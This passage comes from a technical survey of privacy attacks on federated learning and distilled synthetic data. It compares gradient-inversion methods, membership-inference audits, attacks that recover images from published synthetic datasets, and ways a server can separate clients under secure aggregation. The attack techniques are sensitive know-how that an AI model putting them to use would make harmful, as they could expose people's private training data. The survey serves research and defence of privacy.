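The first part compares only the directions of the gradients, so the attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises noisy images. More recent attacks make stronger assumptions. *GUIDE* (2025) describes attacks that search only among the images a pretrained generator can produce. Some details may then come from the generator rather than the client, as with FedDGM's trucks.

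### Simulating the client's training

Most early attacks assumed that clients send a single gradient. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on gradient leakage, points out that real updates come from many local steps. The server therefore can't see the intermediate weights or which images the client put in each batch.

*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) simulates the client's training. The attack first estimates how many examples of each class the client has. It then trains the global model on random images for the same number of steps as the client, compares the resulting weight change with the real one, and differentiates back through all the steps to adjust the images so that the difference shrinks. This is nearly the same calculation as trajectory matching. The main differences are that the attacker uses as many images as the client has, gives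 them realistic labels and adds a constraint based on how clients train.

The attack uses the fact that each of the client's images appears exactly once per epoch, in an unknown order. It reconstructs every image separately for each epoch and penalises differences between epochs in a summary that doesn't depend on order, such as the average image. Finally, it matches similar reconstructions from different epochs and averages them.

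The researchers tested this on clients with 50 images each, using CIFAR-100 and FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, the typical pixel error is 10% of the brightness range, and each additional 6 dB halves the error. They counted an image as recovered if its PSNR was above 20 dB on FEMNIST or 19 dB on CIFAR-100. The table shows the share of images recovered when the attacker knew how many examples of each class the client had.

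| Client's local training | FEMNIST: simulation | FEMNIST: single gradient | CIFAR-100: simulation | CIFAR-100: single gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, batches of 5 (10 steps) | 42.3% | 37.7% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 5 epochs, batches of 5 (50 steps) | 63.1% | 13.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 epochs, batches of 5 (100 steps) | 65.5% | 8.3% | 58.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 epochs, batches of 1 (500 steps) | 49.5% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 1.3% |

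Treating the update as one big gradient works badly after 50 steps, but the simulation recovered far more images after five epochs than after one. Dimitrov and colleagues think this is because the client uses every image several times, which gives the attacker more evidence about each one. The simulation did clearly worse only with the longest training, which had 500 steps.

When the attacker also had to estimate the class counts, the attack still recovered more than 45% of FEMNIST images after 100 steps. It got about 5 of the 50 labels wrong after 100 steps and 14 after 500.

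The attacker also has to know the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. An attacker who runs the server usually knows these, because the server sets the training protocol, but one who intercepts the messages might not.

### Searching between the two known models

Simulating a long training run takes a lot of memory and time. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (Zhu, Yao and Blaschko, 2023) avoids this simulation by looking for a single set of weights at which the gradient on the client's data has the same direction as the whole update. It searches only along the straight line between the weights the client received and the weights the client returned, so the attack has one extra number to adjust.

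A model with two weights shows why such a point can exist. Let the loss be ½x² + 5y², and let training take very small steps from (1, 1) to about (0.5, 0). The total change, start minus end, is (0.5, 1). Compared with that change, the gradient at the start, (1, 10), is too steep in y, and the gradient at the end, about (0.5, 0), is not steep enough. At (0.556, 0.111), on the straight line between the start and end, the gradient is (0.556, 1.11), which is parallel to the total change.

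This argument doesn't hold for three or more weights, because a path that winds like a corkscrew may have no suitable point on the line. But in tests with 50 FEMNIST images, more than 90% of the size of every gradient during local training lay in a single plane, so the two-weight argument was a good approximation. After 50 epochs, the gradient at the best point on the line had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update.

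For 50 CIFAR-100 images and 100 local steps, SME's reconstructions averaged 21.7 dB, compared with 19.5 dB for the simulation and 14.8 dB for the single-gradient attack. A hundred such attacks took 1.6 hours with SME and 67.6 hours with the simulation. On FEMNIST, SME and the simulation produced images of about the same quality.

The CIFAR-100 simulation matched the client's weight update more closely than SME did, but its images were worse. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko suggest that different datasets can take the model from the same starting weights to the same final weights. A small matching error therefore doesn't prove that the reconstructed images are the client's, just as the regression trajectory didn't determine the individual points.

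Later attacks allow the path to bend. *NL-SME* (2025) searches for the best point on a curve between the two models. Ghosh and Bhattacharya average the gradients at seven points along such a curve, which is closer to what the client's training actually adds up. They compared the attacks on CIFAR-100:

| Attack | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 15.01 dB | 12.28 dB |
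| Single gradient with a diffusion image prior | 19.93 dB | 18.60 dB |
| SME (straight line, one point) | 21.88 dB | 18.26 dB |
| NL-SME (curve, one point) | 25.77 dB | 20.29 dB |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya (curve, seven points) | 26.52 dB | 23.20 dB |

Zhu, Yao and Blaschko consider images below 18 dB visibly corrupted. The images SME recovered from updates of 250 local steps in 2023 were only just above that threshold, while the newest attack's are well above it. Running NL-SME for seven times as many iterations on the 250-step updates made its images about 1 dB worse.

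The image prior mattered nearly as much as the model of the path. Using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, as the prior made the single-gradient attack slightly better than SME at 250 steps. Combining such a prior with a curved path would be an obvious next step for an attacker.

### Combining several rounds

A server that keeps one client's updates from many rounds has several sources of information about the same data. Li and colleagues tested how much this helps when a client computes a gradient on the same batch of images in ten different rounds. Because the model's weights differ each time, each gradient adds new constraints on what the images could be. The attack runs a separate search for each gradient and regularly replaces all ten sets of candidate images with their pixel-by-pixel median, so that a few failed searches can't spoil the result.

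| Images in the batch | One gradient | One gradient, median of several searches | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.38 dB | 16.47 dB | 24.85 dB |
| 8 | 13.03 dB | 13.59 dB | 22.19 dB |
| 16 | 12.86 dB | 13.10 dB | 19.35 dB |

The middle column shows that, for batches of 8 or 16, most of the improvement comes from the extra gradients and little from taking the median. Text also became easier to recover with more gradients. For batches of eight news articles and a network with three convolutional layers, the best reconstructions contained 31% of the words with one gradient, 41% with five and 61% with ten.

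These gains depend on strong assumptions. Each client has to send a single gradient per round, and the same batch has to recur ten times. With 100 examples, there are about 186 billion possible batches of eight, so this repetition will practically never happen if the client draws a fresh random batch each time. It does happen if the client divides its data into fixed batches once and reuses them, or has so little data that it all fits into one batch.

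The server also has to work out which gradients belong to the same batch. Li and colleagues group them by their recovered labels and then by the similarity of the gradients. The grouping was correct 76% of the time for batches of 16 images from ten classes, and always correct with 100 classes. Partial participation did little to stop the attack, because the server could collect the ten gradients from rounds that were far apart. In a simulation with 20 clients, reconstruction quality fell from 24.36 dB when all of them took part in each round to 22.32 dB when a fifth did.

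*AGIC* (2022) relaxes the requirement for identical batches. If two batches from different epochs share an image, the attack uses a single candidate for that image in both searches, so both gradients help determine it. Two complete epochs provide at least two gradients for every image, even if the client reshuffles its data.

The extra rounds need not be close together, but early ones help most. *Twice the Gradient Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning* finds that, in federated recommendation systems, combining gradients still works when they are up to 230 training steps apart, and that the attack becomes less effective as the model converges. Gradients shrink as training proceeds. In one small network, Li and colleagues measured gradients about 100 times smaller after 100 epochs than after one.

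FedAvg makes it easier to find rounds that share data, since a client usually trains on its whole dataset whenever it takes part. But each update combines many hidden training steps. Li and colleagues tested only single gradients, so their improvement of about 9 dB for eight images can't simply be added to the results for FedAvg updates.

### When the server alters the model

Gradient inversion, the simulation, SME and its successors, and the multi-round attacks all work when the server only observes clients' updates. Dimitrov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a server gets much better reconstructions by changing the weights or architecture it sends to clients.

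One way to recover an individual example is to make a neuron respond to only that example in the batch. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 5, and a neuron outputs x − 3 when this is positive and zero otherwise, only the 5 activates it. The gradient for the neuron's weight is then five times the gradient for its bias, so dividing the first by the second gives exactly 5, as in the regression with a single example. A server that chooses the weights can set up many such neurons with different thresholds and recover many examples without any search.

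*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), an evaluation of different types of gradient inversion, concludes that clients can easily detect such changes. This only protects clients who check, and on a phone, the company that runs the server often also writes the software that would do the checking.

Hitaj and colleagues' attack also interferes with training, but the attacker is a client that uploads misleading weights. The server may be honest, so hiding individual uploads from it doesn't stop the attack.

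### How well the attacks work under realistic conditions

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a gap between attacks demonstrated under controlled conditions and the risk in real deployments. The gap matters for regulation because, according to the paper, Swedish regulators increasingly treat federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided that organisations properly assess its specific risks.

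Reconstruction quality depends heavily on the network's design and how long it has been trained. In one example from Li and colleagues, the original gradient inversion attack reached 18 dB on an untrained AlexNet, an older image classifier. Adding normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network, reduced this to 14 dB, and adding ReLU functions as well reduced it to 12 dB. With the unmodified network, quality fell to 14 dB after 20 epochs of training and 8 dB after 40. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) also found that attacks on location data tended to succeed less often in later rounds.

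A failed attack doesn't always mean the data is safe. In the location experiments, one method often recovered nothing, but the researchers stopped every attack after 200 iterations, and this method often needed more than 20,000.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* concludes that FedAvg with several local steps inherently resists gradient inversion by optimisation, and recommends it as a protection. It also lists batch size, image resolution, repeated labels, the stage of training and the architecture as important factors. The recommendation fits the results for attacks that treat an update as a single gradient, which recovered almost no CIFAR-100 images after 50 or more steps. But it fits the newer attacks badly, since the simulation recovered six times as many of those images after five epochs as after one.

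But the newer attacks have succeeded only on easy targets. Dimitrov and colleagues, Zhu, Yao and Blaschko, and Ghosh and Bhattacharya all report their main results for small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. The first two groups ran their main experiments in the first round, when the weights were still random. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko note that no attack at the time could recover a dataset of a few hundred images, and their own results got worse as they increased the client's data from 50 images to 200. They tested only plain gradient descent and warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam might interfere with the attack.

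A phone that joins in the first round with 50 small images is therefore at much greater risk than a hospital that trains a large network on thousands of scans. These experiments don't show whether the amount of data, the size of the network or the stage of training protects the hospital. Crediting the number of local steps would be unwise, because that is the one factor newer attacks have largely overcome.

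## Privacy tests of distilled synthetic data

Synthetic data can also reveal training examples, although less directly than a client's update. Anyone who receives the synthetic images can look for training examples in them, or train a model on them and use it to test whether a particular real photograph was in the original data. Most published tests use datasets distilled with full access to the original data, access that a federated server doesn't have.

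### The claim of "privacy for free"

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) argued that dataset condensation, another name for dataset distillation, protects the privacy of the people in the original data as a side effect. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their theory covers distribution matching, a method that uses no weight trajectory. The method passes real and synthetic images through many networks with random weights, and adjusts the synthetic pixels until both sets produce the same average features. If the networks are linear, the two sets only need to have the same average image, and the method shifts all the starting images by the same amount until the averages agree.

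The three people in the earlier example, aged 31, 47 and 72, have an average age of 50. If the synthetic set starts as the random numbers −5 and 5, it ends as 45 and 55. These values depend on the real ages only through their average, to which each of n people contributes a share of 1/n. If the synthetic set starts as two of the real ages, 31 and 47, both move up by 11, to 42 and 58, and still differ by 16 years. If it starts as many real records, its average nearly matches the real average from the beginning, so the final records are almost unchanged copies of real ones.

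Dong and colleagues also concluded that, if a person's record is not among the starting images, removing it from the n real examples changes the distribution of models trained on m synthetic examples by an amount of order m/n. This change is small when the synthetic set is much smaller than the real one.

They also attacked models trained on synthetic images, and measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%. Guessing has an advantage of 0% and a perfect attack has 100%. On CIFAR-10, with a synthetic set 1% of the size of the real one, they obtained these results for a simple attack that flags examples with low loss:

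| Training data | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|
| Random sample of real images | 92.8% |
| Distribution matching, started from real images | 64.2% |
| Distribution matching, started from noise | 1.06% (± 1.20) |

Dong and colleagues reported that initialising the synthetic data from real images exposes those images. Their case for privacy depends on random initialisation, where LiRA, a stronger attack, also did no better than guessing. A LiRA attacker trains many models, some with the example in question and some without, and checks which group the target model's confidence resembles.

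### The reply

In *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) objected first to the comparison with real images. Dong and colleagues had computed the 92.8% figure on only the sampled images and an equal number of others, but the 1.06% figure on the whole dataset. Even a perfect attack on the random sample must score badly over the whole dataset, because most members were never sampled and so had no effect on the model.

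Suppose 25,000 of 50,000 images are members, and the model trains on 500 of them. A perfect attacker identifies those 500 and labels every other image a non-member. It is right about 25,500 images, or 51%, so its advantage is only 2%. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the baseline this way, they measured 1.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the result for distribution matching.

By this measure, distillation protected people no better than training on a few hundred of their unaltered photographs. The people in those photographs have almost no protection, as the 92.8% shows, but this is not visible in the average over all members.

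Distillation also lowered accuracy. The model trained on the distilled images reached 59%, while the best CIFAR-10 models exceed 96%. Carlini and colleagues trained the same network directly on the real images with DP-SGD, the standard form of differentially private training. It reached 61% with a formal guarantee (ε = 8, where a smaller ε is stronger) and 77% with too little noise for a meaningful one. The attacker's advantage was 2.8% and 3.0%, respectively. Both are higher than the 1.06% for the distilled images, but Carlini and colleagues consider the differences to be within the margin of error. Earlier work had reached 64% and 66% accuracy at ε = 2.

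Dong and colleagues had also reported an "empirical" ε of 2.30, the logarithm of the ratio between an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the measurement is statistically sound, the true ε is at least 2.30, but it could be larger because a better attack might achieve a higher ratio. An average can also hide certainty about a minority of records. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with an overall ratio of 1.22 could still never be wrong about an identifiable tenth of the dataset.

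To show how much an average can miss, they made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image of a chosen class and the other with that image and one more. They ran distribution matching on each version many times, starting from noise, and trained a model on every result. By querying the models with the extra image, an attacker could tell in 100% of cases which version had produced them. The distilled images of that class were based on only one or two photographs, so the extra one made an obvious difference.

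Their objections to the theory are equally serious. In the linear case, the method only recentres its starting images, so it can't turn noise into useful training data. (Dong and colleagues did get about 27% accuracy from images distilled with linear networks.) The bound also assumes that training produces weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ))

If the loss on any one example can vary by at most B, a model drawn in this way satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2B, whether or not anyone distilled the data first. The assumption would therefore also make ordinary training private if B is small. Membership attacks on ordinary models show that real training doesn't behave this way.

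The attacks did find almost no average members when distillation started from noise, but that is all that remains of the original claim. It gives little reassurance to someone with unusual data.

### An audit of the most exposed examples

In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) tested distillation on examples that are especially easy to identify. They chose 500 CIFAR-10 images at random and gave them wrong labels. A network can only learn that a particular cat is labelled "dog" by memorising that image, because other cat photographs don't teach it the wrong label. The loss on that image therefore differs greatly between models trained with and without it.

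They repeated each method 32 times. Each of the 500 test images was in half of the training sets, and the other 49,500 images were in all of them. They then used LiRA to attack the final models, which were ResNet-18 classifiers trained only on synthetic images. The 32 models provide 8,000 tests of members and 8,000 of non-members, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, eight non-members are misclassified as members.

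The synthetic sets contained 1,000 images per class, a fifth of the original number. They started from private CIFAR-10 images, noise, or images from the part of CINIC-10 that doesn't overlap with CIFAR-10. A model trained without protection had 94.78% accuracy, and LiRA identified every mislabelled member.

| Method | Starting images | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.33% | 18.02% |
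| Distribution matching | Outside | 75.00% | 0.18% |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| Gradient matching | Private | 84.43% | 17.74% |
| Trajectory matching | Private | 81.81% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching | Outside | 80.42% | 0.18% |
| Difficulty-aligned trajectory matching | Private | 84.54% | 1.29% |
| DP-SGD, less training | None | 83.26% | 0.40% |
| DP-SGD, more training | None | 90.36% | 9.31% |

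Trajectory matching from outside images looks very safe. Its rate of 0.18% means that LiRA correctly identified about 14 members while wrongly flagging eight non-members. Guessing would find about eight members. DP-SGD's 0.40% corresponds to 32 members. The gap between these two rates is uncertain because only eight errors set the threshold.

Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the methods they tested offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD. For trajectory matching from outside images, that depends on how one weighs accuracy against privacy, since DP-SGD was 2.8 percentage points more accurate but had a slightly higher attack rate. DP-SGD's clearest advantage was speed. Distillation took about 40 times as long as unprotected training, and DP-SGD took less than half as long as distillation.

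Neither method gave a useful privacy guarantee. The DP-SGD models used so little noise that ε was about 44 million for the one with 83.26% accuracy and 180 million for the other. Their low attack rates, like those for distillation, are only measurements, and a better attack could raise them.

Some of the 80.42% accuracy may also come from the outside images, as some of FedSynSAM's benefit may have come from StyleGAN. Trajectory matching started from 10,000 photographs of the right ten classes, and Zhao and Zhang don't report how well a model would do if trained on those photographs without distillation. When trajectory matching started from noise, accuracy was too low for Zhao and Zhang to include the result. Cazenavette and colleagues had lost little accuracy by starting from noise with a single image per class, so the difficulty may be specific to large synthetic sets, and DynaFed needed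 only 150 images.

### How starting images leak

To find the source of the leak, Zhao and Zhang looked separately at mislabelled images that were used as starting images and those that were in the private dataset but not used this way.

| Method, with private starts | Identified if used as a starting image | Identified if not |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 88.89% | 0.16% |
| Gradient matching | 88.70% | 0.09% |
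| Trajectory matching | 7.02% | 0.11% |
| Difficulty-aligned trajectory matching | 36.05% | 0.24% |

Nearly all the measurable leakage came from the starting images. The optimisation itself passed on almost nothing about the other mislabelled examples.

The difficulty-aligned method's overall rate of 1.29% looks similar to ordinary trajectory matching's 1.51%, but its starting images were five times as likely to be identified. Combining the overall rates with those in the second table implies that about 20% of the mislabelled members became starting images in the first three methods, as expected when 1,000 of 5,000 images are chosen at random, but only about 3% did in the difficulty-aligned method. A selection step that tends to skip mislabelled images would explain this. The low overall rate would then be partly an artefact of the test, and might not mean lower risk for people whose correctly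 labelled images were used as starting images.

Zhao and Zhang attribute the lack of leakage from the optimisation to the timing of memorisation. A network first learns patterns that many examples share and only later fits the mislabelled exceptions. Ordinary trajectory matching used segments that started in the first 40 of 100 epochs, and the difficulty-aligned method used segments that started no later than epoch 60. Their measurements showed that the networks had not yet strongly memorised the mislabelled images at these stages, so the optimisation could transfer little information about them to the synthetic data.

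### Low scores with visibly copied images

Trajectory matching from private images had a low attack rate, but its synthetic images were obviously copies. Zhao and Zhang show pairs in which the private photograph is recognisable in the synthetic version. Anyone who received the synthetic dataset could see the photographs without a membership attack.

The attack missed this because it examined only the final model. Suppose a starting image is a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Distillation changes its pixels slightly, and the final model memorises the changed picture as a dog. LiRA queries the model with the original photograph and the usual flipped and cropped versions. The model responds to these much as it would to any other cat, so LiRA finds little sign that the model trained on this one. Zhao and Zhang suggest that trajectory matching acts like an unusual form of data augmentation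 that the attacker doesn't know how to imitate.

Artificial images can also leak private information without closely resembling the private images. In data-free distillation, a "teacher" network trains on the private data, a generator makes artificial images that reproduce the teacher's internal statistics, and a "student" learns to copy the teacher's outputs for them. The student never sees a private image, yet it reached 92.09% accuracy, and LiRA identified 43.38% of the mislabelled members. One artificial image scored only 0.17 for similarity to a mislabelled private photograph, on a scale where identical images score 1, but the teacher's outputs for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. The artificial image had drawn out what the teacher memorised about the photograph, and the student learned part of it.

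This is direct evidence against judging privacy by appearance, as Pi and colleagues do for DynaFed. It also suggests that the choice of checkpoints matters, because the teacher had finished training and memorised every mislabelled image, whereas trajectory matching used networks that mostly hadn't.

### The Information Revelation Attack

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, report far more severe leakage from trajectory matching. Their Information Revelation Attack assumes that a data owner has published a synthetic dataset and nothing else. The attacker also has an auxiliary dataset of similar images, and proceeds in three stages:

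1. **Architecture.** The attacker trains a model on the synthetic data and records how its loss falls from epoch to epoch. A classifier trained on many such loss curves then guesses which distillation method and network architecture the owner used.
2. **Membership.** The attacker trains a local model on the synthetic data and feeds it a photograph. A second network looks at the outputs of all the local model's layers and decides whether the photograph was in the private data.
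3. **Images.** The attacker trains a diffusion model on the auxiliary data. The local model guides it towards pictures that resemble the private data.

The attack's first stage identified the correct combination of distillation method and architecture about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10. Guessing among the five methods and four architectures would be right 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues also prove that two sufficiently similar datasets produce similar loss curves. This helps explain why the same combination gives recognisable curves, but it doesn't establish that different combinations give different curves, which the attack also depends on.

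The experiments don't test whether the first stage helps the other two. The attacker is supposed to use the inferred architecture for its local model, but the local model was always a ResNet-18. The later results were similar whatever architecture the owner had used. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for owners who also used a ResNet-18. An image counts as recovered if a classifier trained on the private data assigns it to the intended class.

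| Distillation method | Synthetic images | Local model's accuracy | Membership TPR at 0.1% FPR | Images counted as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | 1,000 | 54.6% | 3.2% | 77% |
| Trajectory matching | 10,000 | 64.3% | 19.9% | 89% |
| Difficulty-aligned | 1,000 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 94% |
| Difficulty-aligned | 10,000 | 82.5% | 72.7% | 94% |
| SelMatch | 1,000 | 78.2% | 45.7% | 94% |
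| SelMatch | 10,000 | 83.2% | 74.8% | 95% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that better synthetic data leaks more, because a model trained on it ends up with weights similar to the owner's.

The membership rates are very hard to reconcile with Zhao and Zhang's audit. For the difficulty-aligned method, one study identifies 1.29% of the most exposed examples, while the other identifies more than 70% of ordinary ones. Copied starting images can't explain this, because a synthetic set of 1,000 images could have started from at most 2.5% of the 40,000 private images, and the attack identified 76%.

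### Problems with the auxiliary data

A likely explanation is how the attack was trained to recognise members. Chen and colleagues used 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images for distillation and put the other 20% into the auxiliary dataset, labelled as members. But these images weren't used in the distillation, so they can't have influenced the synthetic data. A network that learns to classify them as members must be relying on some other difference between them and the non-members.

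The rest of the auxiliary data came from CINIC-10, which consists mostly of downsampled ImageNet photographs. If the non-members came from CINIC-10, the network could score well by distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from ImageNet ones. It would then classify the true members correctly because they are CIFAR-10 photographs, even if the synthetic data revealed nothing about them.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. The attack's TPR fell from 53.1% to 3.3% when it could see only the local model's final output and not its hidden layers. Hidden layers contain much more information about what a picture looks like, so they would help to tell two collections apart. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to better use of the information in the local model, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Zhao and Zhang avoid this problem because their members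 and non-members come from the same 500 images and differ only in whether a given run included them.

The auxiliary data affects the image results as well, because CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10. Unless Chen and colleagues removed the overlap, the diffusion model may have trained on the same photographs it was supposed to recover.

### What counts as a recovered image

The rule for a recovered image is also weak. Any convincing picture of a horse should pass as a horse, whether or not it resembles a private photograph. Chen and colleagues took the rule from earlier studies, and report how the score depended on the attack's two sources of guidance:

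| Guidance for the diffusion model | Images counted as recovered | Distance to nearest private image |
|---|---|---|
| None (auxiliary data only) | 47% | 1,048 |
| Trajectory term | 68% | 832 |
| Classification term | 91% | 593 |
| Both | 94% | 489 |

The attack "recovers" 47% of images even without access to the synthetic data. Most of the improvement comes from the classification term, but that term trains the generator to produce images that the local model assigns to the intended class, which is nearly what the score measures.

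The trajectory term is supposed to make the generated images reproduce the local model's training path. As printed, however, its formula is

‖η∇ℓ‖² / ‖τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ‖²

where ∇ℓ is the gradient on a generated image and τᵢ are the local model's weights after epoch i. This is smallest when the gradient is zero, so it rewards images that the model already classifies with confidence. Matching the path would require comparing the gradient step with the recorded weight change, as trajectory matching does.

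The distances are somewhat better evidence, since they fall by more than half. However, they are distances between features inside the classifier. Chen and colleagues give no distance for fresh CIFAR-10 photographs, so one can't tell whether 489 is smaller than the distance for an unrelated picture of the same class. They also give no side-by-side results for earlier attacks.

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule can fail even when a class is a single person. The paper examined 27 attack set-ups, mostly on faces and one on dog breeds. A multimodal language model judged whether each generated picture showed the same person or breed as four real photographs. On ordinary photographs, this judge accepted 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones. In one set-up, the classifier rule counted 91% of the generated faces as successes, while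 the judge accepted 28%. Across all 27 set-ups, the classifier rule accepted between 41% and 99% of the pictures that the judge rejected.

The attack searches for whatever makes a classifier confident, and some of these patterns mean nothing to a person. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to share such weaknesses, so using a separate one to judge the reconstructions doesn't solve the problem. In one test, a separate classifier accepted 89% of the failed reconstructions but only 0.9% of unrelated photographs with randomly assigned names.

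Ho and colleagues didn't test on CIFAR-10, so their error rates don't apply to Chen and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, the rule would be inadequate even with a perfect judge, because an image can look like a real horse without being a recovered training example. The attack shows that published synthetic data can reveal how it was made, but it provides much weaker evidence about individual photographs.

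### Synthetic data from a federated trajectory

DynaFed avoids the largest source of leakage in the audit, which is starting synthetic images from private ones. Its server has no private images, so it starts from noise. FedDGM and FedSynSAM also avoid this leakage on CIFAR-10, where they start from a generator's images. In FedPTR's client version, synthetic images start as copies of the client's own photographs, so the client would have to keep the synthetic images to itself.

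DynaFed also uses early checkpoints. It records 20 rounds, or about eight passes over the data, and stops well before the end of the segments that Zhao and Zhang found safe for mislabelled images. Systems that record for longer may be at greater risk. EquFL, for example, can draw on the first half of training.

Early checkpoints may protect some people better than others, though. A network learns a mislabelled cat image late because the label contradicts the rest of the data. If one hospital has all the patients with a rare disease, no other records contradict theirs, so the network may learn the disease early. The audit wouldn't detect this kind of leak because it uses mislabelled examples.

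Averaging may not help in that case either, since no other client has similar data to mix in. The closest analogue is Carlini and colleagues' experiment with one or two photographs in a class. Distribution matching failed that test completely, even though it started from noise. DynaFed uses a different method and a client usually has more than two examples, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it rules out the general argument that a random start and an average over a large dataset are enough to hide everyone.

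No one seems to have published a membership or reconstruction test of synthetic data made from the sequence of global models in federated learning. The closest work is *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dataset Distillation* (2024), which attacks a federated system built on distilled samples. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, and uses their outputs to train a membership classifier. This attack doesn't show what images fitted to a sequence of averaged models would reveal.

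Such a test would matter most for people who receive the images without the models, since the server can attack its own checkpoints directly. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an attack that tracks the loss across rounds to infer whether a particular person contributed any data, provided that the attacker has similar data about that person. The server could run this attack even if the images were harmless.

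A convincing test could adapt Zhao and Zhang's design. Researchers would simulate the federation many times, include each test example in a random half of the runs, and synthesise images from each run's global models. They would need to test whole clients and rare classes as well as mislabelled images, and give the attacker both the synthetic images and a model trained on them. Comparing the results with an attack on the global models would show how much of the information exposed by those models remains in the images. At DynaFed's rate of about an hour per synthesis, 32 repetitions would take less than two days, plus the time for the simulated training.

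## Secure aggregation and differential privacy over many rounds

Secure aggregation hides each client's upload from the server, which rules out most attacks on individual updates. It doesn't hide the global models, so it does little to limit what synthetic data made from them can reveal. Differential privacy can set such a limit, but the noise it requires makes the models less accurate, and the guarantee weakens with every round.

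### What secure aggregation hides

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) describes a common form of secure aggregation in which every pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask. One client adds the mask to its model and the other subtracts it. If the two clients' values are 3 and 5 and the mask is 40, they send 43 and −35. The server can't read either value, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is 8.

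The server needs this sum to compute the next global model, so it still obtains the whole sequence of global models, which is all that DynaFed uses.

*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership attack on single uploads from CIFAR-10 clients. Without masks, roughly 60% to 70% of the examples the attack labelled as members were members. With masks, the share fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. This confirms that the masks work for single uploads, but the paper did not test the attack on the sum of the uploads.

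The sum can also reveal whether a particular example was in the training data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), about a federation of pharmaceutical companies, warns that a participant could learn from the aggregated update that one of the companies had used a particular training example, but not which company, as long as all of them took part in every round. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes a similar point about finished results. A statistical summary tends to fit the people whose data produced it slightly better than it fits others, so an attacker can test how well it fits a given person to infer whether their data was included.

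### Separating clients by comparing rounds

If different clients take part in different rounds, the server can compare the sums. Suppose clients A and B take part in one round, B and C in the next, and A and C in a third, and the sums are 8, 9 and 7. If each client sends the same value both times, the server has three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is A = 3, B = 5 and C = 4.

The same calculation works in larger federations. For random selection among N clients, So and colleagues prove that the server can almost certainly separate all of them after N rounds if the share selected in each round isn't close to 0% or 100%.

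The proof assumes that each client's model stays the same, which the paper describes as the worst case. In practice the models change, so each round adds new unknowns as well as a new equation. The assumption is nearly true late in training, when the models have almost converged, or if the server sends out the same global model several times in a row. It is a poor approximation for DynaFed's first 20 rounds, when the models were changing quickly and the server would have had 20 equations for 80 clients.

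An attacker may not need a client's whole model, though. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that recovers only some linear features (weighted sums of entries) of each client's update. The features of the summed update equal the sum of the clients' features, so the attacker can solve the same kind of equations with far fewer unknowns. This gave more accurate membership inference than trying to recover whole updates.

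So et al. propose dividing the clients into fixed groups whose members take part together or not at all. With eight clients in four pairs, and four clients per round, the server can choose any two pairs. It may work out the sum of one pair's contributions, but it cannot separate them, however many rounds it records. They also prove that any selection scheme with their privacy guarantee must have this structure.

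Larger groups hide each client better but are harder to assemble, because one offline client makes its whole group unavailable. Suppose 120 clients are each offline 30% of the time, and the server needs 12 of them per round. With groups of three, the server can almost always find four complete groups. With groups of six, it can find two about 70% of the time, and with groups of 12, it can find one only about 13% of the time. In So and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where clients dropped out at rates between 10% and 50%, groups of three, four and six reached about the same accuracy as random selection when clients had similar data, and groups of 12 did worst.

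Fixed groups help only if the server follows the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending clients inconsistent models, however many clients take part. Even an honest server learns each group's sum, so a client gets little protection if it is the only one with some class of data.

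### Clipping and noise

Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set of possible outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

When ε is small, every outcome is almost equally likely with either dataset, so an observer can learn little from the outcome about which dataset the algorithm used. The parameter δ allows for a small probability that this guarantee fails.

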